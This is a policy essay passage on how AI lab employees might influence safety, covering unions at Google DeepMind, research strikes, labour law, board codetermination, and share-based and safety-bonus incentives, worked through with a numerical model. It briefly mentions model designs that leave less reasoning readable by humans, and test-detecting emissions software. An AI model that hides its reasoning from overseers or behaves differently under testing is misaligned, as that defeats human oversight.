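The employees Transformer describes were pleased, but the article also reports that someone working for the super PAC had called OpenAI a "corporate funder" with "a say". OpenAI denies funding or directing the group. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that by July, seven employees had given more than $215,000 of their own money to an opposing super PAC. Staff could evidently make executives uncomfortable enough to issue a statement, but changing how the company tests its models would be a much larger concession.

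### Google's broken promise on weapons

The history of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage, is a warning about concessions of this kind. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on it, and several resigned. Google published a promise not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, and left the project in 2019.

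In February 2025 Google removed that promise from its website. The next year it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. More than 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal, but this time Google went ahead. Maven had continued without Google and had reportedly helped to select targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

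The 2018 protest changed what Google did for several years, which is more than most petitions achieve. But Google had made the promise unilaterally, so it could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement. Protest also became riskier. In 2024 the company fired 28 employees who had taken part in protests against a contract with the Israeli government (The National, *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026).

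Staff at different companies have also tried acting together. When the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter. They argued that the government could play the companies off against one another only if none of them knew where the others stood, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies signed deals with the Pentagon anyway.

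### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

The withdrawal of the weapons promise also started a union campaign at Google DeepMind in London. A software developer there told The National that management had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and had given prepared non-answers to questions at staff meetings. The campaigners hoped management would find it harder to treat a union this way.

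In May 2026, Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition, which would require the company to bargain with the union. Of those who voted, 98 percent were in favor. The ballot did not include staff outside the union (Fortune, 2026). The union then joined Unite, another large British union, in asking Google for recognition on behalf of at least 1,000 employees.

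The campaigners want Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and American militaries and to restore its promise on weapons. They also want an independent body to oversee ethics, and a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds.

Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. Reuters reported that the two sides had 20 working days for talks, which they could agree to extend, before the unions could try to force recognition. The talks failed. A union official said managers had treated them as a "box-ticking exercise", while the company said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of the union.

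Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported that the unions applied on November 12 to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles recognition disputes. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, whose result would bind the company. Steinhorn wrote on December 1 that the vote had not yet taken place and would cover about 1,200 people.

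The 98 percent vote in May does not reliably predict the outcome, because people who join a union usually want it recognized. In November, staff at the British studios of Rockstar Games, the maker of Grand Theft Auto, rejected recognition by 1,163 votes to 381, according to GamesRadar+'s *Following GTA 6 release, Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*. DeepMind's staff have different grievances, but many of them may also prefer to deal with their managers directly.

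Other unions may now find recruiting easier. Since the end of October, British law has given unions a right of access to workplaces, and employers who keep refusing risk fines of up to £500,000. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has agreed to let Prospect, a union with many professional and technical members, meet its British staff. Prospect's demands are more conventional than those at DeepMind. It wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI in its own offices.

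### Research strikes and the right to refuse

Some DeepMind staff have threatened a "research strike", in which they would stop work likely to improve core products such as Gemini but continue their other duties. This would weaken the company's position against rival labs without immediately affecting its customers. Liguori, the former DeepMind researcher, told Steinhorn that labs could not withstand strikes because their systems need constant maintenance. That need gives staff leverage, but it also means a full walkout might leave a dangerous model unmonitored. A research strike is safer because the staff who monitor models and respond to alarms could keep working.

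An individual right to refuse would help people who can't persuade their colleagues to strike. DeepMind's campaigners want this right mainly for military work, such as technology that would let armies automate killing. Doctors and nurses in Britain have a similar right to refuse to take part in most abortions. It spares them from acting against their conscience, but hospitals still carry out the abortions with other staff.

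The same would probably happen at a lab. If everyone with doubts about a project moves to another one, the people who remain may be the least likely to object when something goes wrong. A narrower right, to refuse to sign a statement one knows is false, might do more for safety. Suppose an engineer has to sign a statement that her team ran every test on the final version of a model, and she knows it used last week's version. If she could refuse, someone would have to deal with the problem, provided her manager could not simply ask another engineer to sign. The right would also help her follow the procedure properly, whereas the demands about military contracts are meant to change what management does.

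### Should worried researchers organize or leave?

In November 2026, Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that researchers worried about safety should consider organizing.

Like Belfield in 2020, he starts from the scarcity of top AI researchers. He argues that if a dozen of them threaten to leave, the company will want to negotiate even if the law doesn't require it, so they don't need an officially recognized union. They could call themselves a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. This is plausible for a dozen famous researchers, but much safety work is done by people who are easier to replace, such as the engineers who maintain the tests. Scarcity hasn't always protected people either. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn, even though this was bound to cause bad publicity.

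Alexander also argues that many safety issues are workplace issues, which matters because American law protects employees who act together over working conditions. His examples are whistleblower protection, outside audits, the staffing of safety teams and the automation of AI research, which threatens researchers' own jobs. The argument works well for staffing but less well for decisions about whether a model is safe to release, because those affect the people who built it no more than anyone else.

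A third claim is that an employee organization could make executives' promises more believable. If a lab promises to hire independent evaluators, the public currently has to take its word. An employee organization might notice if the lab broke that promise, and protest. This should appeal even to staff who trust their managers, because it would help those managers convince outsiders. This claim is probably the best part of the argument, although it depends on staff being free to talk about what they know.

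Alexander's most ambitious idea is that staff could make deals across companies. He imagines OpenAI telling its researchers to build a "looped transformer", a design that passes information through the same parts of a model repeatedly and leaves less of its reasoning in a form that people can read. The researchers refuse and ask their counterparts at Anthropic to do the same. If both groups hold firm, neither company needs to fear that the other will build one first. Alexander concedes that Meta or a Chinese lab could still do so, but he hopes such deals would set a standard that governments might adopt.

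All of this assumes that AI staff want more caution than their managers do. Unions exist to serve their members, whose interests can conflict with public safety. American pilots' unions, for example, have opposed cockpit video recorders for more than 20 years, mainly over privacy, although accident investigators want them. AI engineers who own shares in their employer may want the next release as much as their managers do.

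OpenAI's history gives some support to this worry. In November 2023 more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman, whom it had just fired. Altman was back within five days. The board had accused him of a lack of candour, not of neglecting safety, but it controlled the company on behalf of a nonprofit whose mission was to benefit humanity. The staff had as much leverage as Alexander believes, and they used it to defeat the people who were supposed to oversee their chief executive.

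Owners and executives stand to gain the most from a risky release, while ordinary employees share the danger with everyone else. A company that needs its employees' agreement may also act more carefully than one that doesn't, even if those employees are no more cautious than their managers, because either side can then object. But this holds only if employees use their power to block risky releases. If they bargain for a bonus on every release, they will make risky releases more likely.

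Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, gave the opposite advice in his October 2026 piece *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A general argument for leaving is that a researcher who stays helps make the models more powerful, whatever she says in meetings. A researcher who resigns publicly can also tell outsiders things that the company would rather keep quiet.

Coxon's resignation is good evidence that leaving can work, at least once. When he resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote approvingly that he had taken "the group chat public", and colleagues who had kept their fears private began to speak openly. The twentieth resignation will probably attract less attention. Each resignation also removes someone who might have noticed an odd log entry or refused to approve a bad test. Leaving puts pressure on management but does nothing to help the remaining engineers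 follow safety procedures, and the replacement may care less about those procedures.

Alexander doesn't rule out leaving. He recommends that anyone considering it first talk to Psst, a nonprofit that gives legal advice to tech workers, partly because threatening to resign may achieve something that resigning would not.

### What labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act protects American employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, even without a union. Lawyers call this protected concerted activity, and two people can be enough. A lab could not lawfully fire two engineers for jointly complaining that they had to answer alarms every night for a month. If they complained instead that a new model was too dangerous for the public, they might have no protection unless they could connect the danger to their own work.

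Strikers have less security than Alexander's argument might suggest. An American employer may not fire people for an ordinary strike over working conditions, but it may hire permanent replacements, and the strikers must then wait for vacancies. American law also generally does not protect employees who stay at work but refuse part of their job, so a research strike like the one DeepMind's staff have discussed could get staff fired in San Francisco. Strikers there would usually be safer stopping work altogether, but that would also interrupt any safety monitoring they do.

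The act's exclusion of supervisors and managers may leave many senior researchers unprotected. A supervisor is, roughly, someone who uses independent judgment to direct, discipline or hire others for the employer, which could describe the head of a small research team. The Supreme Court has also excluded people who help to set and carry out their employer's policies. In 1980 it ruled that professors at Yeshiva University were managers because they effectively decided what the university taught and how. Under joint governance, a lab that gave its engineers real authority over releases might avoid the ban on company-dominated committees, but the engineers might then count as managers and lose their right to organize.

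An American employer must bargain with a recognized union over pay, hours and working conditions, including workplace safety. It doesn't have to bargain over decisions central to running the business, and which models to release would probably count as one. The two sides may discuss releases if both want to, but the union can't hold up the rest of an agreement over them.

In Britain the scope of compulsory bargaining is narrower still. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays", the standard subjects when the Central Arbitration Committee imposes recognition. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reported in May that business strategy and corporate governance were understood to be out of scope. According to Steinhorn, management now argues that staff can't bargain over which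 contracts and technologies they work on. The company could agree to discuss these subjects, but nobody can make it.

A recognized union in Britain could still threaten to strike, after a separate ballot. The dispute would have to be mainly about matters such as working conditions or how the employer allocates work. A strike to end a military contract might not qualify, but one for the right to refuse certain projects would have a better chance because it concerns who does which work. Even if Google agreed to the demand, the written agreement might not be enforceable in court. British law presumes that a collective agreement is not a legal contract unless the document states otherwise, although terms about individual employees can become part of their contracts. Campaigners who want a promise that Google can't quietly delete would therefore need to check the wording before accepting an agreement.

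These limits restrict a union's control over management more than its ability to help engineers cooperate. Most American union contracts allow an employer to dismiss someone only for just cause and let an independent arbitrator decide disputes. An engineer disciplined after reporting her own mistake could appeal to someone outside the company, which no lab is known to offer now. If she reasonably feared discipline, she could also ask for a union representative to be present when the company questioned her. A union could also bargain over night shifts and the number of people who answer alarms. None of this requires a lab to give up control of its business strategy. An arbitrator might sometimes give a careless engineer her job back, but a lab would have to accept that risk to reassure careful ones.

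### Deals between staff at rival labs

Antitrust law forbids competing companies from making many agreements that limit competition, so labs worry about agreeing to slow down. American unions have an exemption that lets workers act together in their own interests, and Alexander hopes that workers could use it to agree to slow down when their employers can't.

The Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that a union loses the exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose terms on others. In that case, small coal mine owners had accused the United Mine Workers of agreeing with large companies to impose high wages on the whole industry, which would drive the small mines out of business. Researchers at two labs who refused to build a looped transformer could defend their refusal more easily if they had decided on it themselves and could tie it to their working conditions. Their refusal would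 look much more like a deal between the companies if Altman had encouraged his staff to call Anthropic.

Alexander admits his example may be borderline legal. He would welcome a test case anyway, because he thinks the courts might not rule until after the critical period and expects any penalties to be weak. He may be right about the timing, but the researchers would be the ones in court. They would be safer asking for a law that lets labs agree on safety limits openly, under government supervision, which is close to what more than 1,100 of them requested in July.

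## Employees on the board

British law doesn't require Google to bargain with a union over its business strategy, and American law probably doesn't require a lab to bargain over which models it releases. Company boards oversee such decisions, so employees could get a say in them by electing some of the directors. Codetermination is employees' legal right to elect directors or to decide certain matters jointly with management.

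### Board seats and works councils

Germany has the best-known system, which Jäger and Schoefer (2026) describe in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*. A large German company has an executive board that runs it and a supervisory board that appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives. In companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, the workforce elects a third of the supervisory board. In larger companies it elects half, but the shareholders' side can break a tie.

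Employees choose these directors by secret ballot, mostly from among themselves, though unions may nominate outsiders in larger companies. Worker directors see the same papers as the other directors and vote on the same questions, including large investments. They can't block a decision without support from shareholders' directors. Most votes are reportedly unanimous, which could mean that shareholders' directors make concessions to avoid a split vote, or that worker directors rarely oppose them.

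The other level is the workplace, where employees can elect a works council if there are at least five of them. About 40 percent of German workers have one. Management needs the council's agreement on matters such as working hours and the electronic monitoring of staff. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. A works council could delay a night rota for the engineers who answer alarms, but it couldn't veto a new AI model.

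### What worker directors changed

Companies with worker directors tend to be bigger and older than those without, so a simple comparison would be misleading. A German reform made it possible to compare similar small companies founded just before and just after a cutoff date. Until 1994, almost every German stock corporation, however small, had to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board. Parliament then abolished the rule for companies incorporated from August 10 of that year, unless they grow past 500 employees, but kept it for existing ones.

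*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compared companies founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. As a check, it made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. Politicians had agreed on the cutoff only weeks beforehand, and there was no sign that owners had delayed incorporation to avoid worker directors.

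Worker directors made little difference to pay. Estimated increases ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 percent, and the data ruled out a rise of more than about 4 percent. Output per worker was 2 to 8 percent higher, and the companies had, if anything, invested more. Some economists had instead expected workers to use their board seats to direct company money to themselves.

Finland introduced a weaker kind of representation in 1991 for companies with at least 150 employees. Workers and managers could negotiate its form. If they failed to agree, workers could claim a fifth of the seats on either the board or the management group, whichever the company chose. Most representatives joined the management group, where they could speak but almost never vote. One representative later told researchers, "we can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided."

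Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, compared companies that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with companies that had 50 to 149, before and after the law. Relative to the smaller companies, output per worker rose by about 7 percent (with a wide margin of error) and wages rose by about 2 percent. The share of workers who lost or left their jobs each year without moving to another employer fell by about 2 percentage points, from around 16 percent, while the number who left for other jobs showed no clear change. Finland was in a deep recession, so representatives may have had more opportunity than usual to prevent layoffs. A 2008 law that extended shop-floor representation to companies with as few as 20 employees had more limited effects.

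All these outcomes concern pay, productivity, investment or staff turnover. The Finnish study also has one measure related to safety, the share of workers who took more than ten working days of sick leave, whether for illness or after an accident. About 7 or 8 percent did so each year, and the 1991 law made no measurable difference. But Finnish workplaces with ten or more employees must elect a health and safety representative anyway, so a seat in the management group may have added little. Long sick leave is also a poor measure of accidents and almost useless for judging the risk of a disaster.

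Neither study measured whether people followed procedures, reported errors or objected to bad decisions. The closest evidence is about cooperation in general. In a 1992 survey, 78 percent of Finnish managers said the new system had improved cooperation with staff. But Harju and colleagues found no clear improvement in how ordinary employees interviewed in 1997 rated relations with management.

Jäger and Schoefer suggest that codetermination has small effects partly because worker directors are nearly always in a minority, and partly because many European workplaces consult their staff informally anyway. They report similar results from France, where labour relations are more hostile. A worker director might matter more at an American lab with no union or works council, but would also have less support.

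Having worker directors did not stop Volkswagen's engineers from cheating on emissions tests. Workers' representatives hold half the seats on the company's supervisory board, and its works council is one of the most powerful in Germany. The engineers developed software that recognized when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced pollution only then. Volkswagen had put the software in about 11 million cars by the time American regulators exposed it in 2015. Engineers who knew about it were represented on the board, but apparently nobody went through those representatives to stop it. Codetermination did not necessarily cause the fraud, since Caterpillar and Cummins, which had no worker directors, settled similar accusations over truck engines in 1998.

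### The machinists and Boeing's board

In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight. The machinists' union, which represented about 32,000 workers assembling Boeing aircraft in Washington state, was about to begin its first full contract negotiations since 2008. The union's president, Jon Holden, asked for a seat on Boeing's board, which then had 13 members, according to Fortune (2024).

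Holden wanted the seat as a check on management. Axios' *Boeing union wants a board seat and a say on plane safety* (2024) reported him saying that his members were often the last line of defence and that "we have to save this company from itself." In a statement in The Stand, he argued that Boeing's most senior people needed to hear from both machinists and engineers. One director could not have outvoted the others, but could have told them about problems on the factory floor without going through the executives.

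Thomas Kochan, an MIT professor who has studied labour relations at Boeing, supported the idea but warned that a board seat does not guarantee influence. In the 1970s he represented the Teamsters union on the boards of two trucking companies. He told Axios that the companies treated his presence as a trade-off for a wage concession and would not take the workforce seriously as a partner.

Boeing offered the machinists' union meetings instead of a board seat. Under a tentative agreement in September 2024, the union's leaders would meet the chair of the board's safety committee once a year, and a new committee of senior executives and union representatives would meet twice a year, according to Quartz's *Boeing says it will listen to machinists more on safety with new contract*. Members rejected the agreement, mainly over pay and pensions, and went on strike for 53 days. Boeing's *Contract Highlights*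 (2024) shows that the settlement raised pay further but left the rest of the original offer largely unchanged, so the safety provisions apparently survived. The highlights that IAM, the machinists' parent union, published after the vote do not include a board seat.

A year later, two union members were on a board that advises Boeing on its quality system, according to IAM District 751 (2025), the local branch. Workers' safety requests that have gone unresolved for 180 days must now go to someone more senior. Two other members sit on a committee that reviews reports to Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting channel. The union credits this committee with giving team leads the training that managers already received in treating honest mistakes fairly. But the committee was set up in 2023, so it can't be a result of the campaign for a board seat. In May 2026, IAM District 751 (2026) was still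 urging members to file reports and promising that the committee would support them.

These accounts come from the union's newspaper and describe appointments and training without showing that defects fell. Still, a machinist who finds a badly fitted part may get more help from the committee than from a director she will never meet. A director would be more useful for problems with the production schedule or the chief executive.

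### Ferreras's case for sharing control

The Belgian sociologist Isabelle Ferreras wants employees to have much more power than a single board seat would give them. Before the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, she argued that safe AI requires giving AI workers real power in company decisions, and that protecting whistleblowers is not enough. She set out the underlying theory in *Firms as Political Entities* (2017).

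Ferreras distinguishes the corporation from the firm. The corporation is a legal structure in which shareholders own shares, while the firm also includes the people who work there. She calls these people labour investors because they put their time, skill and health into the firm. They can't spread their risk over 50 employers the way a shareholder can spread money over 50 companies.

Ferreras also argues that a firm governs its workers, since managers decide what they do for much of their lives. In a democracy, people are entitled to help choose those who govern them, but in most firms only shareholders can. She compares this to a parliament with a House of Lords and no House of Commons. She would give each firm two chambers. Shareholders would elect one and workers the other, and executives would need a majority in both. At an AI lab, either chamber could block the release of a model. German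 worker directors can't do that, because the shareholders' side can outvote them.

Critics often reply that employees can resign much more easily than citizens can emigrate. This is especially true of AI researchers, because rival labs compete to hire them, although shareholders or founders usually control the new lab too. Even if workers have a right to share control, they may not use it to make AI safer. OpenAI's staff helped to reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, and a chamber of their own would have given them a formal way to do it. People outside the company whom a dangerous model might harm would have no seat in either chamber.

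The effect of a second veto would also depend on which decisions need both chambers' approval. Disagreement blocks a release if both must approve it, but lets a training run continue if both must approve a pause. A system designed for safety would therefore have to require joint approval for the risky step and let either chamber order a pause.

An employee with an ordinary minority seat on the board has the same duties as any other director, so she can't simply vote as her colleagues want, and she may have to keep board information confidential from them. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that directors must act in the company's best interests, which the traditional view equates with its shareholders' interest in profit. This duty is less restrictive at Anthropic and OpenAI because both are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires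 their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Any director, including one elected by employees, could defend a vote to delay a dangerous model on those grounds.

An employee director would probably lose the vote, but she could still make sure the other directors knew what they were voting on. At OpenAI, for example, she could have shown them the emails that two employees sent before the Hugging Face break-in, warning executives about poor monitoring.

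### Who chooses the directors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Employees do not elect a director at either company. At Anthropic, stockholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose the board. The trust is a small independent body whose members have no financial stake in the company, and its appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined the board in 2026, according to Anthropic. The trustees choose their own successors.

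The company's October 2026 filing to go public also gives its seven co-founders a single share, held through their holding company, that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything the trust does not decide. Fortune described the arrangement that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The arrangement ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. Engineers who own shares can vote them, but they can't outvote the founders.

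The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has appointed OpenAI's directors since a restructuring in October 2025 and can remove them. The foundation's directors choose their own successors. Staff own a good deal of OpenAI's stock, but it doesn't let them choose the company's board.

Both structures are meant to let people with no stake in profits overrule people who have one, and it is not clear that employees with valuable shares would do this better. But trustees and outside directors depend heavily on executives for information. Either company could reserve one board seat for a director elected by staff without giving up control. Executives such as Altman and Dario Amodei sit on their companies' boards, but a staff director's role would be to check them.

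### A lab in Germany or France

A lab incorporated in Germany with 1,500 employees there would normally have to let them elect a third of its supervisory board, or half if it had 3,000. The lab could try to claim the exemption for organizations that mainly pursue scientific aims, but a company selling chatbots would struggle to qualify. A lab with fewer than 500 employees can also become a European company, a legal form available across the EU, and then usually keep worker directors off its board as it grows. An American lab with an office in Munich would not have to add worker directors to its board in San Francisco.

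The staff in Munich could still elect a works council, which might do more for safety procedures than a board seat. Management needs the council's agreement to monitor staff electronically, so the council could insist that managers never use the lab's logs to punish an honest mistake. American airlines and their pilots clashed over a similar issue. At an American lab without a union, management can decide how to use the logs without the staff's agreement.

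French law requires public limited companies with 1,000 or more permanent employees in France, or 5,000 worldwide, to have at least one employee director, and two if the board has more than eight other members. Mistral AI, the best-known French lab, began as a simplified joint-stock company, which this rule does not cover. But French employers with at least 50 staff must consult an elected staff committee on matters such as new technology, though they can reject its advice.

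Members of that committee also have a right that suits AI labs unusually well because it covers risks to people outside the company. A member who believes that the company's products or processes pose a serious risk to public health or the environment can formally alert the employer, who must investigate with her. If they disagree, or she hears nothing for a month, she can take the matter to the prefect, the state's local representative. A model that could help someone make a pathogen might count as such a risk, but one that broke into another company's servers probably would not.

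## Profit-sharing and company shares

Financial participation usually gives employees a share of the money but little or no say in how the company earns it, whereas an employee director gets a vote but no extra pay.

### Profits, shares and safety bonuses

Under profit-sharing, a company pays staff part of each year's profit, usually in cash and by a formula announced in advance. If the company makes a loss, an engineer gets nothing, however well she did her job. Share ownership gives her a stake in the company, whose value depends on what investors expect the company to earn over many years. She may hold shares outright, restricted stock units that become shares if she stays long enough, or options to buy shares later at a price fixed when they are granted. A safety bonus depends on a measure of safety, such as the number of injuries or the proportion of required tests that staff complete,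 and a company can pay it even in a loss-making year.

Suppose a lab could release a model in December instead of January by skipping some tests. Profit-sharing would reward staff for the December sales. Shares would too, but staff who held them would also lose money if an accident in March brought down the share price. A bonus for completed tests would reward staff for waiting, unless they could record tests as complete without running them.

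### The case for making staff owners

Supporters of employee ownership argue that owners take a longer view than people on a salary, and that they watch one another's work. Managers can't see most of what an engineer does, but colleagues often can, and those who own shares lose money if the work is careless.

The usual objection is that each employee's share is too small to matter. If 1,000 employees split the profits equally and one of them prevents a $1 million loss by confronting a careless colleague, she gains at most $1,000 but bears all the unpleasantness of the confrontation. Each employee would therefore do better to let someone else speak up, which economists call free-riding.

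In *Worker Responses to Shirking under Shared Capitalism*, Freeman, Kruse and Blasi (2010) examined what workers do about colleagues who slack off, using a national survey of Americans and surveys of 14 companies with some form of group pay. In the national survey, 77 percent gave a score of 7 or more out of 10 for how easily they could see whether their co-workers were working well. In the companies where workers were asked, 59 percent said they had seen a colleague slacking over an extended period. Of these, 46 percent had told a supervisor, 34 percent had talked to the colleague and 29 percent had done nothing.

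Workers with profit-sharing or shares were more likely to act, especially if they also took part in decisions, trusted management and earned a decent fixed wage. They were less likely to act in larger firms, which is consistent with the free-rider argument. Free-riding therefore seems to make group pay less effective, but not useless. However, these findings rely on people's own accounts of what they did or would do, and companies that share profits may also be better run in other ways.

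Marc Knez and Duncan Simester studied a bonus scheme that Continental Airlines introduced in 1995. The airline paid each of about 35,000 hourly employees $65 in any month when it ranked among the top five for punctuality. Punctuality improved, even though each employee had little reason to try harder when so many shared the credit. This was apparently because small work groups monitored their own members. But they were monitoring for lateness, and a mechanic who delayed a plane over a doubtful reading put everyone's $65 at risk.

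The same problem limits what we can learn about safety from the surveys. Freeman and colleagues asked about people who were not working as hard or as well as they should. Employees who own shares and watch one another will enforce whatever they think is good for the company. At an AI lab, they may see an engineer who skips half a test to meet a deadline as the hardest worker on the team, and one who insists on running the full four days as an obstacle.

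### Who pays for an accident

Whether a safety procedure is good for the company depends partly on who pays for the accident it prevents. Suppose an engineer owns a fraction *a* of her company. Following a procedure delays a release, which costs the company *D*, but cuts the chance of an accident by *q*. The accident would cost the company *F* and outsiders *X*.

On average, the procedure saves the company *qF*, so the company's value changes by *qF* − *D*. The engineer's stake changes by her fraction of that:

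*a*(*qF* − *D*)

Society also avoids the damage to outsiders, so its gain is:

*q*(*F* + *X*) − *D*

Say the engineer owns 0.01 percent of the company (*a* = 0.0001), the delay costs the company $20 million, and the procedure cuts the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points (*q* = 0.001). The accident would cost the company $5 billion and outsiders $100 billion. The procedure saves the company $5 million on average, so the company is $15 million worse off after paying for the delay, and the engineer loses $1,500. Society avoids an average of $105 million in damage at a cost of $20 million, a gain of $85 million.

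A larger stake, the natural remedy for free-riding, would here give the employee more reason to skip the procedure. If her stake were ten times as large, she would lose $15,000 by following it. A larger stake makes her care more about the company's interest, but it doesn't align that interest with society's.

Shares help with cheap procedures. If the delay cost only $2 million, the company would gain overall and the engineer would gain $300, although she might not think that worth a lost weekend. The interests of owners and society conflict only when the delay costs between $5 million and $105 million.

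Liability can bring the engineer's financial interest back in line with the public's. If courts made the company pay for all the damage to outsiders, the accident would cost it $105 billion, and the engineer would gain $8,500 by following the procedure. In this example, she would start to gain once the company had to pay for a little over $15 billion of the outside damage. Above that amount, a larger stake would give her more reason to be careful. But a company can't pay more than it has, and shareholders normally can't lose more than their shares are worth. Victims would also have to prove that the company caused the damage.

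In practice nobody knows *q*. With these numbers, the procedure is profitable for the owners if it cuts the risk by more than 0.4 percentage points, but it is worthwhile for society at a cut of about 0.02 points. An engineer who hopes to release on time has a motive to choose a low estimate of *q*, and she may sincerely believe it.

The model also omits conscience, which may be the main reason anyone runs a tedious test properly, and it omits the accident's danger to the engineer herself. American regulators value safety measures at roughly $13 million for each death they prevent. By that standard, if the accident would certainly kill her, the procedure is worth about $13,000 to her, far more than the $1,500 she loses. If the accident would kill one person in 10,000, it is worth about $1.30. Self-interest therefore gives her a reason to follow the procedure if she fears human extinction,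 but almost none if she fears a break-in at another company.

### Safety in worker-owned mills

Ownership should improve safety most where the owners are also the people who get hurt. In a worker-owned plywood mill, the owners bear most of the damage from an accident, so their interests conflict much less with other people's.

Grunberg (1986), in *Safety, Productivity and the Social Relations in Production*, compared ten worker cooperatives with four conventional companies in the plywood industry of the Pacific Northwest. The cooperatives recorded more accidents, which Grunberg attributed to cooperatives tending to record too many and conventional companies too few. If so, ownership may have made workers more open about injuries, as union membership seems to have done in coal mines.

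A later study makes it harder to explain the whole difference this way. Grunberg, Moore and Greenberg (1996), in *The Relationship of Employee Ownership and Participation to Workplace Safety*, surveyed 1,285 workers in the wood products industry rather than relying on the companies' accident records. Some worked at cooperatives or companies with employee share plans, and others at conventional companies with or without a union. On various measures of safety, the cooperatives and employee-owned companies did the same as or worse than the conventional ones.

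Grunberg and colleagues discussed the employee-owned companies' precarious finances as a likely reason. People who fear that their mill will close may keep a dangerous saw running rather than lose a day's output, even at the risk of their own hands. Kardas (1997), in *Employee Ownership, Participation and Workplace Safety*, questioned the study's assumptions, and a comparison of surviving mills in one troubled industry can't settle the matter. The result is still a poor one for employee ownership, which was more likely to improve safety in these mills than it would be at an AI lab.

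### Bonuses for output and for safety

Pay for individual output is more clearly linked to injuries. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that workers on piece rates tended to overwork and ruin their health. Keith Bender, Colin Green and John Heywood tested his claim in 2012 with European survey data. Workers on piece rates were about 5 percentage points more likely to suffer an injury than otherwise similar workers. People who choose piece rates may be more willing to take risks, but the difference persisted when the researchers tried to account for this.

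A bonus for a low injury rate rewards people for hiding injuries as well as for preventing them. If a crew loses its bonus when one member reports a cut hand, the others have a reason to talk him out of reporting it.

A 1999 study by Glenn Pransky and colleagues covered 110 workers doing similar jobs at several industrial plants. Fewer than 5 percent had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but about 30 percent had lost work time or needed lighter duties because of one. Workers' reasons for not reporting included fear of reprisals, and managers wanted to reach a target of no reported injuries.

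It is less certain how much of this silence is due to bonuses. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2012 that a quarter of American manufacturers had safety incentive programs. It found little research on whether these programs affected injury reporting, although several experts believed that rewards for low injury rates discouraged it.

A company can count injuries honestly and reward the wrong thing. Nine of the 11 people killed in the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion worked for Transocean, which owned the rig. The company still paid its executives a safety bonus for that year because its overall rate of recorded injuries was low, and it told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety. After a public outcry, the executives gave the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

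If a lab paid its engineers a bonus for a year without incidents, an engineer who left a network route open could cost her whole team the bonus by reporting it. The lab would do better to reward specific actions, such as running every test in full or tracing the cause of a problem a colleague reported. Someone would then have to check the work itself, because engineers could otherwise earn the bonus by marking tests complete without running them properly.

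### Boeing's changing formula

Boeing tried a broader measure of safety after the panel accident of January 2024. *How Boeing's Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (The Advisors' Blog, 2024) quotes the old and new rules. In 2023, financial results determined 75 percent of the company's annual bonus score and operational results the other 25 percent. For 2024, Boeing raised the operational part to 60 percent in its commercial aircraft business and based it entirely on quality and safety goals. Fortune (2024) reported that the new weights applied to ordinary staff as well as executives.

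Boeing's goals included fewer injuries, less rework and less "traveled work" (jobs that workers pass unfinished to a later stage of production). Together, these are closer to the causes of an aircraft accident than an injury rate alone. But Boeing also counted the delivery of 737 Max aircraft it had built before 2023, which is hard to tell apart from a sales target.

Senior executives could also lose a quarter or all of certain share awards if Boeing was late in completing two safety projects. One was a survey of how well staff had absorbed its safety system, and the other was a set of limits for deciding when an aircraft needed a risk assessment before it moved down the line. To meet the survey requirement, Boeing only had to complete the survey on time, whatever employees answered.

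Boeing largely reversed the change in weights a year later. According to Boeing's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), a single score determined annual bonuses for more than 100,000 employees in 2025. Financial results made up 80 percent of the score, and operational goals, including safety, made up the other 20 percent. Boeing planned to keep this structure in 2026. Many employees outside the scheme, including union members, can earn separate bonuses for safety and quality at their own sites.

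Suppose Boeing scored 150 percent of its target on finances and zero on everything else. Under the 2024 formula for commercial aircraft, the overall score would be 60 percent. Under the 2025 formula it would be 120 percent, so employees would receive more than their target bonus even though the company had failed every safety goal.

Boeing reasonably lists quality and safety among the drivers of its financial results, since rework and late deliveries cost it money. Some safety measures save the company more than they cost, and financial targets encourage these, but not measures that mainly protect other people.

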